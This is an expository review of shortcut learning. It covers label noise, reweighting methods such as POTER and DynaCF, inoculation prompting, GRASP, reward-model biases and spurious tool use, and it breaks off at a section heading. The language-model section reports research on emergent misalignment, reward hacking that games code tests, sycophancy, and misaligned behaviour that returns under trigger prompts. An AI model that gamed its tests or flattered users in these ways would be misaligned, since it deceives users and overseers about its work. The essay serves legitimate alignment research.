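Wrong labels that stay in the training data can make a classifier rely more on a shortcut. Qiao and Low (2024) proved a version of this for a linear classifier in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, and in later experiments label noise greatly reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. The gains reported for noisy-label pretraining do not directly contradict these results, because that method corrects the labels before the final training round. Its clearest gain also came from data with no exceptions to the shortcut, a case in which label noise can do no harm under the theorem.

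### A linear classifier with noisy labels

Qiao and Low studied the kind of linear classifier that Sagawa and colleagues used to analyse reweighting. Its inputs are core features, shortcut features that agree with the correct label on a share γ of the examples, and nuisance features, which are random numbers the classifier can use to memorise individual examples. The classifier is overparameterised, meaning it has more weights than training examples, so many sets of weights fit every label, including the wrong ones. Gradient descent tends towards the set with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) that still classifies every example by a fixed margin.

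Sagawa and colleagues' argument depends on the core feature being unreliable. Qiao and Low instead start with core features that separate the classes perfectly and add noise to the labels.

They compare a classifier that uses only the core and nuisance features with one that uses only the shortcut and nuisance features. Each label is wrong with probability η. With high probability, the shortcut classifier has the smaller norm, or at most an equal one, if

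‖w_core‖² − ‖w_shortcut‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C

where w_core is the first classifier's weights on the core features, w_shortcut is the second classifier's weights on the shortcut features, n is the number of training examples and C is the average amount that memorising one example adds to the squared norm. The left side is the extra cost of using the core features. The right side is the cost of memorisation that they save.

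Suppose there are 1,000 bird photographs, the background matches the bird in 95 per cent of them, and C is 1.

| Wrong labels | Photographs the shape classifier memorises | Photographs the background classifier memorises | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 100 | 140 | 40 |
| 25% | 250 | 275 | 25 |

At 10 per cent noise, 95 of the 950 ordinary photographs have a wrong label, and both classifiers must memorise them. Five of the 50 exceptions also have a wrong label, but it matches the background, so only the shape classifier must memorise them. The background classifier must memorise the other 45 exceptions, which the shape classifier gets right. The shape classifier therefore has 40 fewer photographs to memorise. If half the labels were wrong, both classifiers would have to memorise the same number.

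More data, by contrast, favours the core features. If using them adds 50 more to a classifier's norm than using the shortcut does, the core classifier has the smaller norm once there are more than 1,000 photographs when all the labels are correct, 1,250 when 10 per cent are wrong, or 2,000 when 25 per cent are wrong. Marty and colleagues' compression account has a similar switching point, and label noise increases the amount of data needed to reach it. The harm comes from memorising a limited training set. Qiao and Low show that, with unlimited data, the classifier that gives the correct answers still has the lowest loss, provided that fewer than half the labels are wrong.

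The theorem compares two classifiers that each ignore one kind of feature, but a trained classifier can use both kinds. Qiao and Low point out that a classifier that uses both may have a smaller norm than either of the two. The theorem therefore gives a condition under which gradient descent will not produce a classifier that uses only the core features, but it does not determine how much the classifier will use the shortcut.

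Their simulations show the effect in trained classifiers. They generated 1,000 examples, each with five core features, five shortcut features and 3,000 random numbers. The shortcut agreed with the label 99 per cent of the time, and both kinds of feature had the same variance, so neither was easier to extract. With correct labels, the classifier was almost perfect on new exceptions, the examples where the shortcut disagreed with the label. Label noise raised its error on exceptions much more than on ordinary examples, and tilted the decision boundary towards the shortcut. The shortcut classifier had the larger norm when the labels were correct, but tended to have the smaller norm as noise increased. More data reduced the errors on both kinds of example.

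### Training methods that resist memorisation

If memorising wrong labels causes the harm, a method that discourages memorisation should reduce that harm. Qiao and Low tested two methods that use training data from several environments, such as images from cameras in different places. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises a network if rescaling its scores would change the loss in any environment. V-REx penalises differences in average loss between environments.

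For a single example, the IRM penalty multiplies the ordinary gradient by

1 − 2λm(1 − p)(1 − mp)

where m is the margin, p is the probability the network gives to the label and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ at 100, this factor is negative for margins between about 0.01 and 1.26, so training pushes such margins back towards zero. Qiao and Low suggest that only patterns shared by many examples can carry the network past this barrier.

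They tested the methods on Colored MNIST, where colour agreed with the label for 90 per cent of images in one training environment, 80 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in the test set. The table gives test accuracy in per cent at three noise levels. The last column shows the percentage of wrong training labels that the network fitted.

| Method | No noise | 10% noise | 25% noise | Wrong labels fitted at 25% noise |
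|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.1 | 77.8 | 39.5 | 74.5 |
| Group DRO | 97.3 | 84.5 | 48.3 | 54.5 |
| V-REx | 96.7 | 84.1 | 57.8 | 41.2 |
| IRM | 96.8 | 86.5 | 73.2 | 26.8 |

Standard training is well known to fail on this dataset, which normally has 25 per cent label noise. Without the noise, colour did almost no harm to standard training, so the failure depends heavily on the noise.

Memorisation probably does not explain the whole fall in accuracy. At every noise level, the best method scored just below the share of correct labels, which suggests that the test labels were noisy too. Noisy test labels would account for about 9 of the 19 points that standard training lost at 10 per cent noise. In the usual version of the dataset, colour also predicts the training labels better than shape does at 25 per cent noise, so a network would favour colour even if it memorised nothing. But neither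 point explains why IRM did so much better than standard training on the same data.

This advantage did not carry over to real photographs. On Waterbirds, Qiao and Low treated the four groups as environments and drew equally from each, even for standard training. With 10 per cent noise, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 61.4 per cent for standard training and from 87.0 to 58.8 per cent for IRM. With the same noise but two environments that contained different shares of mismatched birds, standard training scored 64.6 per cent, IRM 63.3 and V-REx 66.6. On four image collections in which the test images came from a new source or style, Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, usually gave the best results.

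The Waterbirds comparison at 25 per cent noise is of little use because even the average accuracy was about 50 per cent for every method, no better than guessing between two classes.

At 10 per cent noise, standard training fitted 33 per cent of the wrong labels on Waterbirds and 32 per cent on Colored MNIST, which does not support Qiao and Low's suggestion that pretrained networks memorise less because they need fewer training steps. IRM differed more between the datasets. It fitted 17 per cent of the wrong labels on Colored MNIST but 30 per cent on Waterbirds, so it had lost most of its resistance to noise. Qiao and Low also suggest, but did not test, that the two Waterbirds environments were too similar, since the reliability of the background differed by less than two points between them, compared with ten points for colour in Colored MNIST.

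### How wrong labels undermine rebalancing

Label noise is especially damaging to methods that give more weight to exceptions, because a wrong label can make an ordinary image look like an exception. If 10 per cent of the Waterbirds training labels were wrong, about 50 of the 56 waterbirds on land would keep the right label, but about 350 of the 3,498 landbirds on land would be labelled "waterbird". If the groups were defined by these noisy labels, only one in eight images in the group "waterbirds on land" would show a waterbird. Group DRO would put extra weight on this group and so push the network to classify landbirds as waterbirds.

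Just Train Twice has the same problem. If its first network used only the background, its error set would contain about 216 real exceptions and 455 mislabelled ordinary images. With 30 per cent noise, only 11 per cent of the set would be real exceptions.

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, measured how far such methods fall and proposed one that does not use the network's errors. Their method, POTER, compares training images with a small reference set of validation images that have correct labels:

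1. It passes all the images through a network pretrained on ImageNet to obtain feature vectors.
2. Within each labelled class, it finds the cheapest way to match the training images to the reference images, where the cost of a match is the squared distance between feature vectors. This is an optimal transport problem.
3. For each training image, it calculates a value f, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image counted for more.
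4. It gives each image a weight proportional to e^(−f/τ), where τ controls how unequal the weights are, and trains the network once with these weights.

A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" looks unlike the real waterbirds in the reference set, so f is high and the weight is low. The weight is also low for images from overcrowded regions, which contain many similar training images but few reference images. When Jo and colleagues added no noise, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 0.3 for landbirds on land.

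The next table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent at three levels of uniform noise. END gives more weight to images selected using the network's uncertainty. KNN-RAD first corrects labels that disagree with those of similar images, then refits the last layer. Jo and colleagues took the figures for END and Just Train Twice from the work that introduced END.

| Method | Waterbirds, 0% | Waterbirds, 10% | Waterbirds, 30% | CelebA, 0% | CelebA, 10% | CelebA, 30% |
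|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 52.2 | 89.3 | 66.9 | 54.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 84.6 | 56.5 | 2.7 | 82.2 | 74.8 | 15.1 |
| END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 70.2 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 85.3 | 90.4 | 87.6 | 78.2 |

Just Train Twice did worst at 30 per cent noise, as the make-up of its error set would suggest. In Qiao and Low's tests, noise reduced a pretrained network to guessing on Waterbirds, but POTER's results show that this does not always happen.

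POTER's advantage depends on the dataset and on clean validation labels. On CelebA at 30 per cent noise, it was less than one percentage point ahead of END. On CivilComments at the same noise level, POTER, KNN-RAD and a method that reweights by loss all scored about 63 per cent. When Jo and colleagues corrupted 30 per cent of the reference labels on Waterbirds instead of the training labels, POTER's accuracy fell from 90.9 to 82.5 per cent. The size of the reference set mattered less, since about 60 images were enough to reach 89.8 per cent accuracy.

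A few wrong labels can do great damage if they fall only on the smallest groups. A waterbird on land with the label "landbird" directly supports the shortcut. Mislabelling 60 per cent of the 240 mismatched birds in Waterbirds affects only 3 per cent of the training set, but it raises the agreement between background and label from 95 to 98 per cent. Jo and colleagues tested KNN-RAD and POTER on this kind of noise. As the share of wrong labels among the mismatched birds rose from 10 to 60 per cent, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1 to 7.5 per cent for KNN-RAD and from 90.0 to 78.3 per cent for POTER. KNN-RAD probably fell so far because wrong labels eventually outnumber correct ones among similar images, so its correction step spreads the errors.

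On CelebA, where the noise affected only blond men, KNN-RAD fell from 79.4 to 63.7 per cent and POTER from 90.6 to 84.8 per cent. Even 60 per cent noise in that group changes only about one training label in 200.

### Noise in pretraining data

In all these experiments, the wrong labels remained until the end of training. Chen and colleagues instead put the noise in the pretraining data and used correct labels for the final tasks. When they kept the pretrained features fixed, slight noise improved performance on new images of a familiar kind, but any noise worsened performance on images in new styles.

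They explain this by how the features spread over different directions. For a table of feature vectors, each singular value σᵢ measures how strongly the vectors extend along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing by the total gives shares pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσ. Chen and colleagues calculated

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ and −log p₁

where p₁ is the largest share. The left-hand measure is the entropy, which is high if the features spread evenly. The other is high if the leading direction is weak. With singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1, for example, they are 0.94 and 0.36. With 4, 2, 2 and 2, they rise to 1.33 and 0.92.

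Noisy pretraining spread the network's features across more directions and weakened the leading one. Chen and colleagues argue that a little extra spread gives a new linear classifier more features to work with, but that much of the spread at higher noise levels comes from memorised errors. They think accuracy on new styles falls because the weakened leading direction is the one that transfers best.

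The evidence for this account is mostly correlational. A further test used a small extra network, trained on top of the fixed features with penalties that strengthened the leading direction and made the features less redundant. For a large CLIP model trained on web data, accuracy on new styles rose from 66.9 to 70.3 per cent, compared with 68.4 per cent for the extra network without the penalties. This supports the account, but the penalties changed several properties of the features at once, and the result does not show whether the leading direction carries core features or shortcuts.

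In *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to a vision transformer and to CLIP pretraining on about 27 million captioned images. They found the same pattern, including when the noise affected only some of the ImageNet classes. The gains from slight noise were sometimes very small. In one object-detection test, average precision rose from 38.5 with clean pretraining to 38.6 with 5 or 10 per cent noise, then fell to 37.9 with 30 per cent.

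The follow-up also retrained more of the network, which brings it closer to noisy-label pretraining. The researchers compared training a new final layer, training small modules added inside the network (LoRA), and retraining every weight. The more they retrained, the smaller the difference between clean and noisy pretraining became. The difference was no longer prominent in a fully retrained ResNet-50, but a clear gap remained in the transformer. They retrained with AdamW, an optimiser that combines momentum and weight decay, the techniques that erased a memorised solution in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Noise did not improve accuracy on new styles at any stage.

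### How these results fit with noisy-label pretraining

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so no single comparison shows why the results differ.

| Experiment | Wrong labels in final training? | Same data in both stages? | What it measured | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-label pretraining on slab data | No | Yes | Accuracy with the shortcut shuffled | Less reliance on the shortcut |
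| Linear classifier | Yes | One stage only | Error on exceptions | More reliance on the shortcut |
| Rebalancing on Waterbirds and CelebA | Yes | One stage only | Worst-group accuracy | Large losses for most methods |
| Noisy ImageNet, new final layer | No | No | Accuracy on new styles | Lower accuracy |
| Noisy ImageNet, all weights retrained | No | No | Accuracy on new styles | Little change for ResNet-50, lower for the transformer |

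Once the labels are corrected, the noise rate η is zero and the threshold in Qiao and Low's theorem returns to its original value. In their linear model, a noisy first stage should then have no lasting effect. They cite a proof by Soudry and colleagues that the weights after t steps of gradient descent are w*·log t plus a remainder that grows much more slowly, where w* is the smallest-norm solution. The starting weights affect only the remainder, so their influence on the decision boundary eventually disappears, but slowly enough that a training run of normal length could still show traces of it.

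The gain on slab data must therefore come either from training that stopped before this point or from something a linear model lacks, such as the many separate solutions where a deep network can get stuck. Liu and colleagues found networks stuck in such solutions but did not test for shortcuts. The idea that correcting the labels turns a harmful kind of noise into a helpful one is still a conjecture.

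**Exceptions to the shortcut.** Under the theorem, noise can make a shortcut more attractive only when the shortcut has exceptions, meaning examples where it does not match the label. The linear feature in the slab data had none, so γ is 1 and the threshold is zero at every noise level. Vashisht and colleagues' results partly follow this pattern. Noisy pretraining did worse with exceptions than without them on Waterbirds and on dominoes with clothing, but not clearly worse on dominoes with two digits.

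One possible mechanism is that the network memorises the exceptions, along with the wrong labels, during the noisy stage. The exceptions would then produce almost no gradient in the second stage, although they are the examples that could teach the core feature. None of these studies measured this, but recording the loss on the exceptions when the labels are corrected would be a simple check.

Chen and colleagues' follow-up found that label noise in pretraining has less effect when more of the network is retrained. They always retrained on a new dataset, whereas Vashisht and colleagues kept the same images and most of the labels. This overlap should make the pretraining noise matter more, which is plausible but untested because no experiment here varied only the dataset.

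A network may score lower on sketches because it relies on the colours and textures of photographs, or simply because its features are worse. Chen and colleagues' tests do not distinguish between these explanations, so noisy pretraining could in principle reduce reliance on one shortcut and still lower accuracy on new styles. Measuring their pretrained networks' worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds would test this.

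A direct comparison would use slab data in which the linear feature matches the label 95 per cent of the time. Three sets of networks would train for the same number of steps: one on correct labels, one on noisy labels (10 per cent wrong), and one on noisy labels first and then correct ones. Qiao and Low's theorem suggests that the networks trained only on noisy labels would rely most on the linear feature. If the networks switched to correct labels relied on it less than those trained only on correct labels, the benefit of noisy pretraining would extend to data where the shortcut sometimes fails. If they relied on it more, the benefit seen on the original slab data would probably be limited to cases where the shortcut never fails in training.

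## Shortcut remedies for language models and reward models

Like a bird classifier, a language model learns shortcuts because an easy feature predicts the answers in its training data. The remedies differ because a language model begins its final training with most of the features it needs and can follow written instructions. Developers can ask for the unwanted behaviour during training so that it does not become the model's default, or they can prevent the weights from changing in one direction. Reward models, which score a language model's answers, are harder to correct because a language model trained for a high score may exploit a second flaw once the first is gone.

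### How fine-tuning teaches a shortcut

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of prompts and answers for a particular task. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce whatever the answers have in common, whether or not it is part of the task.

Fine-tuning examples can share a character rather than a word or a topic. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on programs with hidden security flaws, and it also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, attribute this to the instructions for generating the programs, which described a malicious author and so gave every example the same malice. When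 Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as teaching material, the misalignment did not appear.

### Inoculation prompting

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed this method at the same time, in two papers that are both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. It has three steps:

1. Add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour.
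2. Fine-tune on the original answers without changing them.
3. Leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model later answered ordinary prompts in English, but still often in capitals.

Wichers and colleagues explain that the instruction removes the pressure to learn the behaviour. If the model already writes Spanish when told to, the Spanish in the training answers adds little to the loss and so produces little gradient. This resembles gradient starvation, but here the effect is useful, and the instruction takes the place of the feature that the network learns first.

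They also give a rough formula. Let T* be the strength of a trait in the training answers, T₀ its strength in the untrained model's answers when the prompt contains the instruction, and k the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts. Training then changes the trait on ordinary prompts by

k(T* − T₀).

Suppose the training answers score 80 out of 100 for flattery, and the untrained model scores 10 on ordinary prompts and 70 with the instruction. With k at 1, inoculated training raises flattery by 10 points and ordinary training raises it by 70. The formula also applies to traits the developer wants, so a good instruction should not bring those out. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, asking for brief answers during training let the model learn playfulness without brevity. But asking for playful answers also stopped it from learning empathy, probably because playful answers tend to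 be empathetic.

### The restaurant review experiment

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on a shortcut similar to using a water background to identify a waterbird. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt also listed the topics of the review, which made the shortcut easier to learn. They reversed the pattern in the test data, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. They tried six inoculation prompts and averaged the results over at least ten training runs.

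The best prompt stated the shortcut as a fact: "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." It recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. The worst prompt was an order: "Give reviews with the ambiance category a higher sentiment than other reviews." Even this worked substantially better than leaving the training prompts unchanged and adding a corrective instruction at test time, which made only a small difference. Prompts that named the wrong topic, such as food or shoe size, did much worse than accurate ones, so the benefit does not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

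A developer can compare prompts before fine-tuning. The more a prompt made the untrained model rely on ambiance, the higher the accuracy after training with that prompt (correlation 0.90). In three other tasks, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69. This comparison doesn't help if the untrained model doesn't follow the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful behaviour often failed to produce it, possibly because the models refused.

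The designer must be able to describe the shortcut in advance, which here meant knowing that ambiance went with high ratings. Unlike Group DRO, the method doesn't require anyone to label individual examples. The description can sometimes be broad. Tan and colleagues found that "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. But small changes in wording can matter. In a test where models learned to agree with users' answers to maths problems, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

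### Inoculated models can still show the behaviour

Inoculation makes the unwanted behaviour less common by default but does not remove it. When Wichers and colleagues told the inoculated review model to use ambiance, it relied on the shortcut more than a model without inoculation did. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on data that led them to identify as Hitler. After inoculation with one prompt, none of their answers did so on ordinary prompts, but 90 per cent did when that prompt was present. In a related test with a different prompt, inoculation lowered the rate of misaligned answers only from 11 to 6 per cent, and some harmless-looking system prompts raised it again.

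*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought the behaviour back more strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to the one it had during inoculated training. Similarity of internal state predicted the effect better than similarity of wording. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tried to prevent this by replacing the English instruction with a new token that users cannot enter. The method worked for reward hacking (here, writing code that games its tests) but failed for flattery and harassment. They concluded that even for reward hacking, it had hidden the behaviour instead of removing it.

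The experiments may also be confounded by the added sentence itself. If it is the same in every training prompt, a model may learn to show all its new traits, including the wanted ones, only when that sentence is present. Riché and Warncke (2026) studied this in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, using seven set-ups. Varying the wording of the instruction helped the wanted trait appear on ordinary prompts, but it also made the unwanted trait more common. Some of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come from the model learning less in general, though the poor results with irrelevant prompts suggest that this doesn't explain all of it.

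### Finding a shortcut direction without labels

Inoculation does not help against a shortcut nobody has anticipated. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method, GRASP, looks for the shortcut in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights. It uses LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction ΔW to each of many weight matrices.

1. Fine-tune the model in the usual way.
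2. In each correction, find the strongest direction, meaning the vectors u and v of length 1 for which uᵀΔWv is largest. Here v is a pattern in the layer's input and u is the change it causes in the output.
3. Discard the corrections and fine-tune again from the original model. At every step, replace the gradient g of each matrix with g − (uᵀgv)·uvᵀ, which removes the part along that direction.

The method assumes that a shortcut such as a malicious persona pushes the weights the same way in every example, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues proved that the match between the direction found and the true shortcut direction is then at least

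1 − 2M/(A√r)

minus an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. A is the average strength of the shortcut's gradient, M is the strength of the task's average gradient, and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads. If A is five times M and r is 16, the match is at least 0.9. If the shortcut is no stronger than the task, the guarantee is much weaker or empty, and the method might block part of the task instead. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the direction before removing it, so a person may still have to judge whether it is a shortcut.

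GRASP leaves the original model's use of a direction intact and only prevents fine-tuning from adding to it, whereas P-ClArC erases a direction from an image network's activations. The table compares GRASP with ordinary fine-tuning on three datasets. The experiment on the first dataset used a model with 32 billion weights, and the other two used one with 1.5 billion.

| Training data | Measure | Ordinary | GRASP |
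|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers to general questions | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code | Insecure programs on coding prompts (the task) | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to general questions | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Bad medical advice | Match to the training style on medical prompts, 0 to 5 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | Probability of a right-leaning answer on other topics | 0.473 | 0.397 |
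| Right-leaning financial posts | Substance of financial advice, 0 to 5 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

On insecure code, GRASP also kept misalignment down for longer than a version that found the direction from labelled answers. Misalignment with the labelled version was 0.6 per cent after one pass through the data and 3.3 per cent after two, while with GRASP it was still zero after three. On medical advice, erasing the direction from the finished model's activations lowered misalignment to 0.3 per cent, but also lowered the match to the training style from 2.28 to 1.18.

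In the financial experiment, GRASP removed a little over half of the political drift, but the model still gave worse advice than it had before any fine-tuning. The original model's probability of a right-leaning answer was 0.336, and its advice scored 1.69 for substance. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also chose datasets that were likely to fit their assumptions. A narrow shortcut, such as ambiance in restaurant reviews, may not leave such a dominant direction.

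### Shortcuts in reward models

Developers also train language models on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. The loss is the same as for the bird classifier, except that the margin m is now the preferred answer's score minus the other's. If people choose the longer answer more often, giving longer answers higher scores lowers the loss, even when the extra words add nothing. Confident wording and agreement with the user (sycophancy) can become shortcuts in the same way. A language model trained to raise the score then learns to write answers with these features.

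Moya and colleagues showed in earlier work that collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not fix the bias, because it comes from patterns in the data rather than a shortage of it. Two methods from 2026 instead change which comparisons the model learns from.

**Counterfactual reweighting.** Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, give less weight to comparisons that seem to depend on a shortcut. Before training, they use simple rules to make edited versions of each preferred answer, with different formatting, length or tone but the same content. During training, they measure how much the edits change m and how often they make the reward model prefer the other answer. The comparison's weight is

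max(0.1, 1 − s)

where s is the average change in m plus a penalty for reversed preferences. An average change of 0.9 is therefore enough to reduce the weight to its minimum. The edited answers serve only as a test, and the reward model never trains on them.

They trained two Qwen3 reward models and tested them on RM-Bench, which includes a hard set where surface cues mislead. On this set, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 50.0 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on easy comparisons hardly changed. Guessing between two answers would score 50 per cent, so the smaller model improved only from below chance to chance level. On another benchmark, RewardBench 2, the larger model improved by only 0.1 points overall.

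The timing of the measurement matters, as it does for the first network in Just Train Twice. When Liu, Miao and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, accuracy on the hard set fell to 38.5 per cent, lower than with ordinary training. The reward model had not yet learned the shortcuts, so its reactions to the edits were a poor measure of which comparisons depended on them. DynaCF would also work poorly if almost every comparison depended on the shortcut, because it would give them all low weights and leave the reward model little else to learn from.

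**Selected ties.** A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in the shortcut, such as the same answer with and without emojis. Training picks the winner of each tie at random, so the shortcut does not predict it. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, asked which ties are most worth adding. They mainly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more probable the model makes it than the original model did. Averaged over both choices of winner, the gradient from a tie is

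(β/2)·tanh(m/2)·d

where m is the difference in score between the two answers, d is the difference in their shortcut features and β is a constant. If the model already scores both answers equally, m is zero and the tie teaches nothing. The cheapest version of the method therefore trains a model without ties, measures m for every candidate tie and keeps those with the largest differences. Moya and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, no other rule that uses only these differences does better on average, to a first approximation.

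They tested this on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to recommend the better of two hotels. Quality depended mainly on price, distance and star rating, but seven other details, such as the age of the building, correlated positively with quality in training and negatively in the test. In the other task, the model had to choose the safer of two answers, which usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test.

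| Task | Accuracy with 500 random ties | Accuracy with 500 selected ties |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. In a small neural reward model trained on artificial data, 500 selected ties raised accuracy by about 7.5 points more than 500 random ones. The method still requires someone to know the shortcut and change it without affecting quality. This is easy with emojis but harder with length, since shortening an answer usually removes some of its content.

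Ties use random labels only where the two answers are equally good, so these labels contradict only the shortcut, whereas the flipped labels in noisy-label pretraining also contradict the core feature. Moya and colleagues did not test noisy-label pretraining, and neither did the papers on inoculation prompting, GRASP and DynaCF.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Correcting a reward model can look successful and still lead the language model to exploit something else. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to raise its score from a reward model, minus a penalty for each token in the answer. They compared two penalty strengths with no penalty, using four random seeds for each.

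| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the length penalty worked. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages expressing doubt because doing so takes words. Similarly, when Group DRO corrected one of the two shortcuts in UrbanCars, image networks relied more on the other.

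They illustrate the mechanism with a simple model in which each feature has a variance of 1. If the reward gives length a weight of a, removing that weight changes the average of another feature by

−ρa/β

where ρ is the feature's correlation with length in the original model's answers, and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from that model. If confident answers tend to be shorter, with ρ at −0.5, a at 0.2 and β at 0.1, confidence rises by one standard deviation. The reward's weight on confidence has not changed at all.

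The experiment does not fully separate this effect from that of an overly strong penalty. Lamparth and colleagues chose fixed penalties without first measuring how much the reward model favoured length. The strongest penalty may have overcorrected for any length bias and rewarded brevity itself. Shorter answers might also leave less room to work out a fact. A penalty matched to the measured bias would better test whether correction itself causes the harm.

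Independently of this experiment, they proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. In the proof, the reward model, correction and test answers stay the same, and only the language model that training starts from changes. The correction succeeds with one starting model and fails with another. Training moves each model towards answers that the fixed set may not represent.

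RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 are tests of this kind, so DynaCF's gains on them do not show how a language model would behave after training on its scores.

Lamparth and colleagues applied a published correction for length bias to five reward models, and the average correlation between score and length across all prompts fell in magnitude from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this new bias was stronger than the original correlation with length. They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out the substitution of one bias for another. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two different language models, or to select among their answers, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

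### Tool-using agents and irrelevant cues

Shortcuts can also affect what a language model does before it answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from Python. They added an irrelevant cue, such as a label that looked like a web index entry, to every factual question and rewarded the agent only for correct final answers.

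In the counterfactual test, the agent received the same maths problems with and without the cue, so any increase in searches must come from the cue, apart from random variation. The table shows search rates in per cent on two sets of maths problems. The last column is for agents trained with the remedy.

| Cue | Maths problems | Without cue | With cue | With cue, after remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
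| Web index label | DeepMath | 2.7 | 22.6 | 0.0 |
| Web index label | GSM8K | 0.9 | 40.1 | 0.2 |
| Request for answer tags | DeepMath | 1.7 | 23.4 | 0.0 |
| Request for answer tags | GSM8K | 0.0 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| "Reference" tag | DeepMath | 1.8 | 9.5 | 0.2 |
| "Reference" tag | GSM8K | 1.2 | 21.3 | 0.1 |

Adding a cue at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points in agents trained without one. Checking only final answers can miss the problem. With the web index label, the agent searched on 40 per cent of the GSM8K problems, but its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than without the label.

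Code-like cues on the maths problems did not create a similar habit of using Python. Yang and colleagues think this is because the agent never got better at maths. Its accuracy on maths stayed between 45 and 50 per cent during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent. The meaning of the cue also mattered. When they put code-like cues on the factual questions, which the agent did learn, searches on maths problems rose by at most 3.5 points. With the answer-tag cue, the effect was clear when at least 80 per cent of the training examples with the cue were factual questions, but largely disappeared at 70 per cent. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

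The remedy was to reward the choice of tool as well as the answer. A correct answer earned the agent 1 point, and each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary cost it 0.5 points. This nearly eliminated searches on maths problems without reducing accuracy on them. The judge could assess whether a question required the tool without being given the cue. However, search is almost never useful for these problems, so the results do not show whether the penalty also discouraged searches that factual questions need.

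## Whether gains hold across datasets and random seeds

A remedy that works well on one dataset can do worse than standard training on another. For example, noisy-label pretraining consistently raised out-group accuracy on Waterbirds across ten runs, but just as consistently lowered accuracy on one set of domino images. Results also vary with the random seed, which sets a run's initial weights and data order, and with the rule for choosing the final network.

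### Disagreement between benchmarks

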